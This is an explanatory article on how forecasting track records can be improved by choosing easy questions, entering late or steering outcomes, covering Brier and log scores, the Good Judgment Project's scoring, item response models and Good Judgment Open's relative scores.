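# Gaming forecasting track records through selective choice of questions

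## How forecasts are scored and why the choice of questions matters

A probability forecast is a number attached to a statement about the future, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 5% chance that a particular government falls by June. Forecasting tournaments and websites collect these numbers on questions with a fixed deadline and an answer that anyone can check afterwards. The Good Judgment Project, for instance, recruited volunteers online for a tournament that a US intelligence research agency funded between 2011 and 2015. One of the questions listed in *Compromising improves forecasting*, a reanalysis of the project's data, was whether Joseph Kabila would remain president of the Democratic Republic of the Congo through 31 January 2012. Participants could revise their number as often as they liked until the deadline. After that date the question resolved, meaning that its answer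 was settled as yes or no.

A forecaster's track record consists of their resolved predictions, which platforms usually summarize as one average score. A good average can help a forecaster get professional work. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) reports that Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, draws its professional "Superforecasters" from the top 2% of users on its public website, Good Judgment Open. But on most forecasting websites, people choose which questions to answer and when. A forecaster can therefore improve their average by judging better or just by answering different questions, and someone who sees only the average cannot tell which happened.

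### Brier scores, log scores and calibration

The most common score is the Brier score, which Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, proposed for forecasts of rain in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). It is now usually defined as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Brier added the squared differences for rain and for no rain, so his scores ran from 0 to 2. Halving them gives the 0 to 1 scale that most writers now use.

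The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so higher is better. The same 80% forecast scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the event happens and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it does not. The log score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, one of the larger forecasting websites, gives the example of a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9%, which gains 0.009 if the forecaster is right and loses 2.3 if not.

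Both scores are proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score on a question by stating the probability they really believe. The most obvious rule, which awards forecasters the probability they gave to the right answer, is not proper. Metaculus shows this with the roll of a fair die. Somebody who honestly puts the chance of a six at 17% expects a score of 0.72, while somebody who says 5% expects 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who believes 80% and says so expects 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Saying 90% would give 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.17, and saying 70% would also give 0.17.

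Brier complained of forecasters "playing the system", and thought it essential that a scoring scheme influence them "in no undesirable way". But organisers can easily spoil a proper score by attaching the wrong rewards to it. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, points out that a weather forecaster's bonus has to be proportional to the score. If the bonus starts at a threshold, or if only the winner gets a prize, a forecaster who is a little behind does better by gambling on extreme probabilities.

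Calibration is a property of many forecasts taken together. If a forecaster gives 80% to fifty events and forty of them happen, the forecaster is calibrated at that level. If only thirty happen, the frequency is 60% and the forecaster is overconfident. Brier's paper already makes this comparison for 85 rain forecasts. Rain fell on only half of the occasions to which the forecasters had given 80% or more.

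A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much, however. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a papal election with 100 cardinals and a separate question about each. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, since one in a hundred becomes pope. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. This forecaster looks badly calibrated, because 20% of the events given a 10% chance happened. The Brier score is still better for the informed forecaster, at about 0.0085 against 0.0099.

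### How a proper rule can reward skipping

The propriety of a scoring rule concerns people who have already decided to answer a question and has no bearing on whether they should answer it.

Take a forecaster who knows the true probability *q* of an event and states it. With probability *q* the event happens and the score is (1 − *q*)². With probability 1 − *q* it does not happen and the score is *q*². The expected score is therefore

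*q*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *q*)*q*² = *q*(1 − *q*).

The blog post *Can you cheat the Brier score?* explains that a forecaster who gives probability *p* to an event whose true probability is *q* expects a score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first term is the forecaster's own error, which honest, accurate forecasting reduces to zero. The second term depends only on the event, so nobody can expect a score below it. It is 0.25 for a coin flip, 0.24 for an event with a 60% chance, 0.16 at 80%, 0.09 at 90% and just under 0.01 at 99%.

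The result is about as old as the score. In Brier's example, rain fell on three occasions out of ten. He worked out that a forecaster who couldn't tell the occasions apart would do best to say 30% every time, scoring 0.42 on his scale, or 0.21 (0.3 × 0.7) on the modern one. But his formula starts from a fixed list of occasions, so forecasters can't leave out the doubtful days.

Suppose that two forecasters, Anna and Ben, face the same twenty questions. Ten of the events have a true probability of 95% and ten have a true probability of 60%, and both forecasters know this. Anna answers all twenty and expects an average score of (10 × 0.0475 + 10 × 0.24) / 20 = 0.144. Ben answers only the ten questions at 95% and expects 0.0475, a third of Anna's score, although he knows no more than she does. Ben would still expect a better score than Anna if he misjudged all ten of his questions and said 70%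 where the truth is 95%. His error would add 0.25² = 0.0625 to his expected score on each question, raising his average to 0.11.

Real differences between good forecasters are much smaller than this. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, reports scores from ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with people. Adjusted for question difficulty, the scores were 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.103 for the best AI systems of early 2026. Ben gains 0.096 from skipping alone, more than five times that gap. Switching to the log score does not help. Anna and Ben would expect −0.20 on each question at 95% and −0.67 on each at 60%, so Ben would still come out well ahead by skipping the uncertain half.

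Sempere and Lawsen formalized this in two theorems about when a forecaster should skip a question. Both rest on the fact that a new score worsens an average whenever it is worse than that average.

Their Theorem 1 is about expected scores. The forecaster's current average can be written as *a*(1 − *a*), with *a* no greater than one half, so an average of 0.09 gives *a* = 0.1. A question with true probability *q* has an expected score of *q*(1 − *q*), which rises from 0 at *q* = 0 to 0.25 at *q* = 0.5 and then falls symmetrically. The expected score is therefore higher (worse) than the average for every *q* between *a* and 1 − *a*. A forecaster with an average of 0.09 should skip every question whose true probability lies between 10% and 90%, even if they know that probability perfectly.

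Theorem 2 holds whether or not the event happens. Let *b* be the square root of the same average. Sempere and Lawsen show that any forecast between *b* and 1 − *b* is certain to make the average worse. A forecaster who gives a probability *p* below one half scores at best *p*², when the event doesn't happen, and *p*² is worse than *b*² if *p* is greater than *b*. The same argument applies to forecasts above one half, with 1 − *p* in place of *p*, and a forecast of exactly one half always scores 0.25. If the average is 0.09, *b* is 0.3, so any forecast between 30% and 70% makes the average worse. A forecast of 40%, for instance, scores 0.16 if the event doesn't happen and 0.36 if it does.

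The range of questions to avoid widens as a forecaster's average score improves. At an average of 0.16 it covers probabilities from 20% to 80%, and at 0.0475 it covers 5% to 95%. Each near-certain question lowers the average, which then rules out more questions, so somebody who followed Theorem 1 strictly would end up with only questions whose answers were almost certain. Probably few people go nearly that far. A minimum number of predictions also limits this somewhat. Sempere mentions in *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* that Good Judgment Open wanted over 100 from anyone who hoped to become a superforecaster. But such a minimum doesn't stop forecasters from choosing easy questions.

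The people who write the questions can also improve a track record by choosing easier ones. *Can you cheat the Brier score?* discusses an average score of 0.072 over about 80 questions, which Anthony Aguirre of Metaculus cited in an interview. Metaculus was then asking whether SpaceX would land people on Mars before 2030. The post suggests that a rival website with equally skilled users could have got a better average by asking whether it would happen before 2020. There is no sign that Metaculus chose easy questions to improve its average, as the post acknowledges, but the 0.072 figure alone could not show whether it had.

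The usual remedy is a relative score. An absolute score, such as a plain Brier average, compares forecasts only with outcomes, while a relative score subtracts what the crowd or the other forecasters scored on the same question. If the crowd also knows the true probabilities in the twenty-question example, Anna and Ben both score zero and Ben gains nothing by skipping. Researchers who rank forecasters routinely make this kind of correction. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) standardises scores within each question because users could otherwise get ahead by selecting easier ones, and *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) subtracts the score of the median of the eleven preceding forecasts. But averaging relative scores creates new reasons to skip questions. Suppose the crowd gives an event 5% and one forecaster knows for certain that it will not happen.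 A forecast of 0% beats the crowd by only 0.05² = 0.0025, whereas Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters tend to lead by 0.05 or more on average, so a perfect answer lowers the forecaster's average. Adding up relative scores instead of averaging them removes this problem but rewards people who copy the crowd. Crowds also differ from one tournament to the next, and MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores across tournaments with different events.

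### Picking, timing and steering

Forecasters can improve their records without getting better at forecasting, either by picking easy questions or by waiting to forecast. An event that seems 60% likely in January may seem 97% likely in the week before the deadline, so a forecaster who enters only then faces an easy question instead of a hard one. How much this helps their score depends on how the platform averages scores over time.

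A forecaster who steers chooses work, not just questions, with outcomes that are easy to predict. For example, an engineer's bonus might depend on how well she forecasts the success of her own projects. Honest forecasts would give her an expected Brier score of 0.25 on an ambitious project with an even chance of success and 0.0475 on a routine one with a 95% chance, so she could do better by dropping the ambitious project. Picking and timing distort only the record, but steering also prevents the ambitious project from happening.

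The classical theory of scoring rules is of little use here because it assumes that forecasters cannot affect what they forecast. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) note in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that McCarthy stated this assumption in a 1956 paper, ruling out any influence on the event by the forecaster or by the person paying for the forecast. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) drop the assumption in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They prove that for every strictly proper rule (one under which only the honest forecast gets the best expected score), there are cases where a forecaster with influence scores best by saying something they do not believe. They also warn that such a forecaster may have a reason to bring about more predictable outcomes.

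In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI system publishes the chance of a run on a bank, and readers see it before deciding whether to withdraw their money. Three forecasts make themselves true. If the system publishes 10%, the chance of a run really is 10%, and the same goes for 60% and 90%. All three forecasts are honest, and their expected Brier scores, by the formula above, are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. Among these honest forecasts, a probable collapse therefore scores better than an uncertain outcome and the same as a probable rescue.

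All of this can happen without anyone meaning to cheat. *Unconscious Economics*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that incentives work on people in at least two ways besides deliberate calculation. People drift towards whatever has been rewarded before, and those whose habits already fit the incentive rise to the top. For example, a video-maker who happens to like lurid titles gets more views, and so more influence, without changing anything. Sempere thinks the same mechanisms may be at work in forecasting tournaments. If a thousand equally good forecasters differ only in which questions they like, a ranking by average Brier score will put those who prefer near-certain questions at the top, and anyone who recruits from the top 2% will recruit them.

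The drift can affect even people who understand the problem. In a forum post, *A complaint about using average Brier scores*, one forecaster explains why it makes no sense to compare averages over different questions. The forecaster still noticed being put off highly uncertain questions when their workplace added Fatebook, a tool for recording predictions, to its chat system. This is a single anecdote, but the forecaster knew the flaw in the score and mentions no prize for scoring well.

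### Choosing questions as a skill

Forecasters also have a legitimate reason to choose their questions, because their time is limited and knowing where effort will make a difference is a skill. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who co-founded Good Judgment, made this the first of his "commandments" for aspiring superforecasters and called it triage. Good Judgment's *Philip Tetlock's 10 Commandments of Superforecasting* advises forecasters to skip "clocklike" questions, which simple rules of thumb can more or less answer, and "cloud-like" ones, where even elaborate statistical models do no better than chance, and to work on the questions in between.

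Sempere and Lawsen mention this advice when they discuss selective picking, and object that a platform should not reward forecasters for finding easier questions when its clients need answers to particular ones. This seems a little unfair to Tetlock, since he also tells people to skip the easy questions. A forecaster who wants a good plain Brier average should answer the clocklike questions, because an event that everybody can see is 98% likely takes a minute's thought and has an expected score of 0.02. Somebody who followed Tetlock's advice would skip it, work on harder questions and finish with a worse average than Ben's.

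A calculation by Paleka and colleagues shows how much the two kinds of advice differ. In their example, a forecaster must answer a hundred questions, fifty about events with a 50% chance and fifty about rare events with a 5% chance. If the forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly but has no insight into the others, the average score is about 0.125. If the forecaster instead has enough insight into the even-chance events to lower their scores from 0.25 to 0.15, the average is about 0.1, even with no special knowledge of the rare ones. A forecaster who must answer everything therefore gains most by working on the uncertain questions, while one who is free to skip gets the best average by avoiding them.

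Sempere and Lawsen's complaint still applies in another form. A government that wants to know whether a war will break out needs an estimate, however hard the question is to predict, and it gets little help if all the good forecasters have good reason to choose other questions. But free choice may also give organisers useful information about forecasters. *Effects of Choice Restriction on Accuracy and User Experience* proposes comparing the questions forecasters select with their accuracy, to find out how well they know their own expertise, and then giving more freedom to those who know it well. In *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017) note that scoring rules use only the forecasts a person reports, not which questions the person chose, and ask whether good and bad forecasters choose differently. If they do, the questions a person skipped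 are evidence about that person's skill, which an average over the answered questions leaves out.

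## The Good Judgment Project: volunteers who could skip questions

In 2011, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research branch of the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, launched the tournament that produced the first superforecasters. As Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) recount in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, the National Academy of Sciences had just published a report arguing that the agencies should systematically track the accuracy of their analysts' forecasts. IARPA responded by having five university teams compete to collect and combine forecasts of world events. The tournament ran for four seasons, until 2015, and the Good Judgment Project won it. IARPA chose the questions, so no team could improve its record by asking easy ones.

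The project's volunteers could answer whichever questions they liked. To enter, they needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests. The project paid $150 for the first season and $250 for the second to anyone who had forecast on at least 25 questions, regardless of accuracy. It rewarded accuracy with status rather than money. Leaderboards showed the 20 best Brier scores in each experimental group, and at the end of the year the project moved the top 2% of forecasters into elite teams.

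The volunteers skipped many questions. In *An IRT forecasting model*, Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017) count over 4,300 forecasters and over 300 questions in the first three years. The average forecaster answered 55 questions a year, and almost two thirds of the possible forecaster-question pairs had no forecast.

### A score for skipped questions

With a plain Brier average, the leaderboards would have favoured anyone who, like Ben, kept to near-certain questions. The project avoided this by also scoring people on the questions they skipped. According to Mellers and colleagues, a skipped question earned the average Brier score of the other people in the same experimental group. One participant remembered the rule slightly differently, as the median score of the group members who had answered. Statisticians call this way of filling in missing scores imputation, and the arithmetic is simplest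 with the median.

Suppose Anna and Ben belong to a large group whose members all know the true probabilities. Ben answers the ten questions at 95% and skips the ten at 60%. He now receives the median score on each skipped question, with an expected value of 0.24. His expected average over all twenty questions is (10 × 0.0475 + 10 × 0.24) / 20 = 0.144, the same as Anna's. If he misjudges his ten easy questions and says 70%, his expected average rises to 0.175, which is worse than Anna's, whereas under the plain average he would still have beaten her.

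As before, a forecast of *p* has an expected score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). On a yes-or-no question, the median score is the score of the group's median forecast, *m*, so skipping has an expected score of (*m* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term cancels, so how easy the question is no longer affects the choice between answering and skipping. Answering gives a better expected score whenever *p* is closer to *q* than *m* is.

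Giving skipped questions the median forecaster's score creates a new reason to be selective. If an event has a 60% chance and the median forecaster says 40%, somebody who knows the right figure expects a score of 0.24 from answering and 0.28 from skipping. Lower scores are better, so answering gains 0.04. The same person gains nothing by answering a question at 95% where the median forecaster also says 95%, so the harder question is now more attractive. But if the group correctly puts an event at 90% and a forecaster's own guess is 60%, the expected score is 0.18 from answering and 0.09 from skipping, so the forecaster should skip it.

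The project intended volunteers to be selective. Mellers and colleagues write that forecasters had an incentive to answer if they believed they knew more than the average person in their group. This resembles Tetlock's triage, because it encourages people to answer questions where they have something to add. But forecasters also had to judge how much other people knew, which must have been difficult for the volunteers who worked alone.

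It matters somewhat whether the project used the mean or the median score. Suppose the true probability is 60% and the other five forecasters say 30%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 90%. The expected median score is 0.24, but the expected mean score is 0.28 because the 30% and 90% forecasts are so poor. A sixth forecaster who says 50% has an expected score of 0.25, so this person does better to answer under the mean but to skip under the median. A rule based on the mean therefore encourages more people to answer.

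Either version also pulls everyone's average towards that of the group. A forecaster who beats the median by 0.04 on 25 questions and skips 75 others beats it by only 0.01 on average over all 100, and so ranks below someone who beats it by 0.02 on every question. This gave good forecasters a reason to answer many questions, while weak ones had little reason to answer more than the 25 required for payment.

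Researchers have used the same method against late entry. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* scores the project's forecasters on each day a question was open, a way of weighting time that has its own flaws. For the days before a person's first forecast, it fills in the median score of those already forecasting, so latecomers can't leave the difficult early days out of their score. The paper fills in nothing for questions that a person skipped entirely.

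### Correcting for difficulty afterwards

In their analysis, Mellers and colleagues left out the filled-in scores because these would only have made forecasters look more alike. Leaving them out again rewarded people for choosing easy questions, so they standardised the scores. They subtracted the average score on each question from each forecaster's Brier score on it, then divided the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores on that question were spread. A standardised score of −1 means that a forecaster did one standard deviation better than the average person who answered the same question.

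This correction matters because how well somebody did on a given question in the project depended more on the question than on the person. In *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues deleted a random 30% of the forecasts in one set of the project's data and tried to predict how much probability each deleted forecast had given to what happened. A model that used only the identity of the question explained about 15% of the variation, and one that used only the identity of the forecaster explained about 5%.

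After Mellers and colleagues standardised the scores, the differences between people were fairly stable. They studied 743 forecasters who had taken part in both of the first two seasons and made at least 30 predictions. These forecasters had attempted an average of 15 of the first 25 questions to close, and the researchers used those questions to select the 100 best and the 100 worst. The two groups still differed by 0.54 of a standard deviation over the remaining 174 questions. Luck would not have produced such a lasting gap. Choosing easy questions can't explain much of it either, because the standardised score compares people only with others who answered the same question.

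However, those others are not always the same people. A competent generalist will look below average on an obscure question about a central bank if only specialists answer it, but will look good on a popular question that attracts beginners. Standardising removes the reward for choosing easy questions, but forecasters can still improve their scores by choosing questions that weaker forecasters answer.

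### Whether good forecasters choose differently

In 2017 Merkle and colleagues took a statistical model that estimates a person's ability from their forecasts and extended it to use data on which questions the person had chosen. They compared the extended model with a simpler one. Good forecasters tended to choose more questions than bad ones, and the extended model could use this pattern. The researchers concluded that data on question selection can provide information that the forecasts alone do not.

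The same four researchers had sketched one way of doing this in *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*. In their model, each person has two traits, forecasting ability and a propensity to respond. The propensity governs how likely the person is to answer a question and may also influence their forecasts.

The finding shows how many questions people chose to answer but little about why. A forecaster who wanted to keep a plain Brier average low would answer few questions, so we would not expect this pattern if the best forecasters had reached the top by skipping. But the project's scoring gave them no reason to skip, because under imputation good forecasters gained by answering more. Some of the pattern is probably people responding sensibly to that rule. Enthusiasm would also produce it, since keen volunteers read more news and answer more questions. So would discouragement, if people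 who were doing badly answered fewer. The finding also does not rule out deliberate selection, because two people who each answer eighty questions may have chosen them in quite different ways.

Merkle and colleagues suggest that their model might also give forecasters a new incentive to participate. Using it that way seems riskier than using it for research. If volunteers learned that answering many questions counted as a sign of ability, weak forecasters could answer every question with little thought, and the number of answers would soon stop indicating ability.

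### How item response models work

The models in these papers come from school testing, where examiners often have to compare pupils who sat different tests. They can't do this with the percentage of correct answers if one test was harder. Item response models solve the problem by estimating pupils' ability and questions' difficulty together.

The simplest version, the Rasch model, places abilities and difficulties on the same scale. A pupil of ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

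1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*)).

The probability is 50% if the pupil's ability equals the difficulty, 73% if the ability is one unit higher, 88% if it is two units higher and 27% if it is one unit lower.

A common extension multiplies the difference *θ* − *b* by a number *a*, the question's discrimination. If *a* is 3, pupils one unit above the difficulty have a 95% chance of answering correctly and pupils one unit below have a 5% chance, so the answer is strong evidence of which kind of pupil gave it. If *a* is 0.5, the chances are 62% and 38%, and the answer is only weak evidence.

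Nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties beforehand, so a computer searches for the values that best fit all the answers at once. People count as able if they succeed on hard questions, and questions count as hard if able people fail on them. Although each estimate depends on the other, the method works as long as the sets of questions overlap enough. It can even compare two people with no question in common, through others who answered some of each person's questions.

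Forecasts are probabilities instead of right or wrong answers, so the models need some adapting. Merkle and colleagues start from the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. They convert it to the probit scale, on which 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2. In the basic version of their model, the converted forecast is

*y* = *μ* + *λθ* + noise,

where *μ* is the easiness of the question, *θ* the ability of the forecaster and *λ* the extent to which ability helps on that question. Abilities have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across forecasters. The full model also lets the easiness change as the deadline approaches. In the project's data all but one of the questions became easier with time, so the model makes some allowance for people who forecast early.

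A forecaster with a worse Brier score can come out ahead in such a model. Suppose Carla answers ten easy questions, on which a typical forecaster gives the eventual outcome 90%, and David answers ten hard ones, on which a typical forecaster gives it only 50%. Carla gives the eventual outcome 80% on each of her questions, and David gives it 60% on each of his. Her Brier score of 0.04 is better than his 0.16. On the probit scale, though, Carla's forecasts are at 0.84, which is 0.44 below the typical value of 1.28, while David's are at 0.25, which is 0.25 above the typical value of 0.

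To turn these gaps into abilities, take *λ* = 0.5 for every question and noise with a variance of 1. For ten questions with an average gap of *d*, the best estimate of ability is then

10*λd* / (1 + 10*λ*²).

The 1 in the denominator comes from the model's starting assumption about how abilities vary, and it pulls the estimate towards the average when there is little evidence. Carla's estimated ability is −0.63 and David's is 0.36. If success on the hard questions were mostly luck, with *λ* = 0.1, David's estimate would be 0.23, because the same results would be weaker evidence of skill.

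Bo and colleagues built a related model around the Brier score. They round each forecast to one of six values (0%, 20% and so on up to 100%) and model the chance that a forecaster gets each of the six possible scores. The ability estimate depends on the sum of a person's Brier scores, each weighted by its question's discrimination. They chose this approach because the project had told its volunteers to minimise their Brier scores, and they thought a measure of ability should reflect the same goal. The earlier model did not reflect that goal, and Merkle and colleagues acknowledge that their ability estimate isn't proper.

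The weights matter most when something surprising happens. Bo and colleagues fitted their model to 157 questions and found that it described the forecasts poorly on 22 of them. Those 22 had an average discrimination of 0.3, compared with 2.29 for all the questions. Thirteen of them had ended in a change from the status quo, compared with 19 of the other 135. Under a plain average, a shock that hardly anyone foresaw worsens the score of everybody who answered the question, which gives an advantage to those who happened to skip it. Giving such a question little weight removes much of this accidental advantage.

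### Predicting later accuracy

An ability estimate is useful to an organiser only if it predicts how well a forecaster will do on other questions. Merkle and colleagues tested this with 241 volunteers who had answered nearly all of 133 yes-or-no questions. They took a tenth of these people at a time, estimated their ability from ten forecasts each, and compared the result with an estimate from 66 other forecasts. Over twenty repetitions, the average correlation between the two estimates was 0.73 for the item response model, 0.59 for standardised Brier scores and 0.48 for plain ones.

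This is less impressive than it looks, because each measure was used to predict itself. The 0.73 means that people with high ability estimates on ten questions tended to have high estimates on others, not that they had good Brier scores there. The model gave a lot of credit for correct forecasts near 0% or 100% and penalised wrong ones only lightly. A preference for extreme forecasts could well be a stable habit, which would raise the correlation without making anyone a better forecaster. Across the 241 people, the ability estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.43 with accuracy, measured by average Brier score.

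In a harder test, Bo and colleagues estimated ability from the first three years and used it to predict average Brier scores in the fourth, for 130 forecasters who had stayed on. Estimates from their best model explained 39% of the variation, only slightly more than the 37% explained by past Brier averages. Estimates from the earlier item response model explained 7%.

But the test may understate what the models can do. The 130 came from the same group of 241 very active volunteers, who had answered most of the questions, so their choices could have done little to distort their plain averages. The fourth-year scores were also plain averages, so they depended partly on which questions people chose that year. A fairer test would use forecasters who had answered very different sets of questions and check their accuracy on a set that all of them had to answer. Bo and colleagues' estimates explained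 10% of the variation in how many questions people answered in the fourth year, compared with 4% for past Brier scores. This agrees with the finding that better forecasters choose to answer more questions.

A later IARPA tournament provided much patchier data. Its first season, in 2018, had 188 questions, and participants answered about 14 each on average. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) applies item response models to all 188 questions instead of only the popular ones, and combines the 2016 model's allowance for time with Bo and colleagues' link to a proper score. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) review it together with the two earlier studies and conclude that such models can estimate forecasters' underlying skill. They value the models chiefly for their flexibility, since a standardised Brier score already corrects for difficulty but can't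 allow for some questions revealing more about skill than others.

### What a skipped question can hide

All these estimates need an assumption about the forecasts that people did not make, usually that they are missing at random. This is weaker than it sounds, because skipping can still depend on anything the model has data on, such as a person's other forecasts, as long as it doesn't also depend on how well the person would have done on the skipped question once the model has accounted for those data. Merkle and colleagues warn that the assumption can fail if, for example, good forecasters can select easy questions, and that it probably does fail in the project's full data. They chose their 241 active volunteers partly to avoid this problem.

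Bo and colleagues think it safe to assume that forecasters select questions strategically, favouring subjects they know and events that look predictable. Yet their main analysis too treated missing forecasts as missing at random, so they tested how much error this might cause. They simulated 300 forecasters with known abilities, deleted between 20% and 80% of their forecasts, and used the model to estimate those abilities from the rest. With complete data, the estimates correlated at 0.97 with the true abilities. With 80% of the forecasts missing, the correlation was 0.88 when they were missing at random and 0.85 when weaker forecasters skipped more often.

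These results are reassuring about people who skip many questions because they are weak forecasters, but the simulations did not include people who skip the questions on which they in particular would do badly. A forecaster might have an ability of 1.5 on Turkish politics and 0 on everything else, and answer only questions about Turkey. An item response model corrects for questions that are easy for everyone, but these were easy for her in particular, and she made no forecasts on other subjects that would reveal this. The model will therefore put her ability at about 1.5, which is right for a client who wants to know about Turkey but would badly mislead somebody recruiting a general forecaster.

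The problem disappears if forecasters don't choose the questions. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) uses item response models to build short reasoning tests in which a person's earlier answers determine the next question. Which answers are missing therefore depends only on observed data, as the assumption requires. Organisers also get the results at once, without waiting months for events to resolve. But reasoning tests are only a rough guide to forecasting skill. Among the Good Judgment Project's volunteers, Mellers and colleagues found a correlation of just 0.22 between accuracy and a combined measure of intelligence.

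## Good Judgment Open: when a forecaster enters and when a question ends

Anyone can forecast on Good Judgment Open, which has more than 100,000 users according to Good Judgment's *Who are the Superforecasters?* Cultivate Labs makes the site's software and also supplied three successive platforms at research institutions: Foretell at Georgetown University, INFER at the University of Maryland, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative at RAND, a policy research institute. RAND has closed its platform but keeps an archive of the leaderboards and the 298 scored questions.

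These sites give forecasters two scores, both based on daily Brier scores. A forecast stands until the forecaster changes it, so if someone says 52% on Monday and leaves it there, the site scores 52% on Tuesday too. Only a forecaster's last forecast of the day counts, according to RAND's *Frequently Asked Questions* of September 2024. A forecaster's plain Brier score on a question is the average over the days on which they had a forecast standing. The sites use Brier's original 0 to 2 scale, and the figures below are halved to fit the 0 to 1 scale.

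Cultivate Labs calls the other score the Accuracy Score or relative Brier score. Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020), in *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*, write out the formula. The site takes the forecaster's average daily score, subtracts the average of the median scores on the same days, and multiplies the result by coverage, the share of the question's lifetime during which the forecaster had a forecast standing:

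relative score = (average daily score − average daily median score) × coverage.

A negative result means that the forecaster did better than the typical participant. Leaderboards rank people by the sum of these scores.

These scores matter to anyone who hopes to reach the top 2% and become a professional superforecaster. Good Judgment describes its selection process more vaguely, citing "accuracy, quality, and other factors". In *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance*, Gregory Lewis (2020), a user of the site, suspects that the company is vague because people would exploit any published formula. The secrecy probably does make gaming harder, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how far the selection rewards picking easy questions or entering late.

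### Waiting for an easier question

Suppose a question asks whether a parliament will pass a bill, and stays open for 100 days. For the first 50 days the best available probability is 60%. Then a small party announces how it will vote, and the best probability becomes either 95% or 5%. An accurate forecaster has an expected daily score of 0.24 before the announcement and 0.0475 after it. Anna forecasts from the first day, so her expected average is 0.144, while Ben waits for the announcement and expects 0.0475. These scores match the ones from the earlier example, where Ben skipped the ten uncertain questions, because he has again avoided the part that nobody could predict well.

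The plain Brier score on Good Judgment Open leaves out the days before a person's first forecast, so Ben gets the full benefit of waiting. Lewis is glad that the site displays a fairly pure measure of accuracy so prominently, but he considers raw scores meaningless unless one knows which questions they cover. One would also need to know which days of each question the score covers.

Comparing each forecaster with the crowd on the same days removes this advantage. If the median participant also gives the right probability throughout, Anna and Ben both have a relative score of zero. Multiplying the relative score by coverage then gives good forecasters a reason to start early. If both beat the median by 0.04 on every day they are present, Anna scores −0.04 and Ben, with half the coverage, scores −0.02. The multiplication works only because the site has already subtracted the crowd's score.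 Multiplying Ben's plain score by his coverage would give him 0.024, as though he had made a perfect forecast on every day he missed.

Forecasters who do worse than the crowd still gain by waiting. Schuler and colleagues had assumed that the formula handled timing properly until they calculated it on data from their own tournaments. In their illustration, four people forecast an event that happens on the third day. Two say 75%, one from the first day and one from the second, and the other two say 25%, also from the first and second days. Lower scores are better, so the early 75% forecast does better with −0.25 than the late one with −0.125. But the early 25% forecast scores 0.25 and the late one 0.125, even though the early forecaster had less information and so a better excuse for being wrong.

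This treatment of early mistakes makes some sense if the site's main goal is a good crowd forecast, since a bad forecast does more damage the longer it stands. It is harder to defend as a measure of skill, and it gives forecasters who doubt they can beat the crowd a reason to wait.

The crowd may also be easier to beat later, because old forecasts still count towards its median. If most participants have not returned since the announcement, the median may still be 60% when the right answer is 95%. Anyone who forecasts 95% then has an expected advantage of 0.35² = 0.1225 a day. Anna and Ben can gain this advantage equally easily, but Ben has skipped the work Anna did to match the crowd for the first 50 days, which gained her nothing.

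A commenter on Lewis's post gives an example of how routine updating can outweigh a better first forecast. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening within a year. Emma says 20% and never returns. Frank says 30% and lowers his forecast steadily to zero as the year passes. If the event doesn't happen, Emma's average is 0.2² = 0.04 and Frank's is 0.3² / 3 = 0.03, so Frank scores better although Emma was right at the start. Lewis calls this "grinding" and thinks its effect is minor. Other commenters defend it because Frank's forecast is better on most days. But a client who needs a forecast a year ahead should prefer Emma, even though her average is worse.

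Forecasters on RAND's platform could also choose when to leave a question. Anyone who left received no scores for later days, which protected people who had no time to update from losing points on a stale forecast. The rule also let someone who had done well early keep the gain without the risk of falling behind the crowd later.

### When a question ends early

Multiplying by coverage causes a different problem if a question can end before its deadline. The site measures coverage against the time the question was actually open. If a question scheduled for 100 days resolves after ten, someone who forecast on all ten has full coverage, not 10%, and each of those days counts ten times as much as it would have if the question had stayed open for all 100.

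Many questions can end early in only one way. A question about whether a president will leave office by December closes with a Yes as soon as he leaves, but it can't close with a No until December. A high forecast in the first weeks therefore helps a forecaster's score a lot if it is right and hurts it only a little if it is wrong, because the many later days dilute the error.

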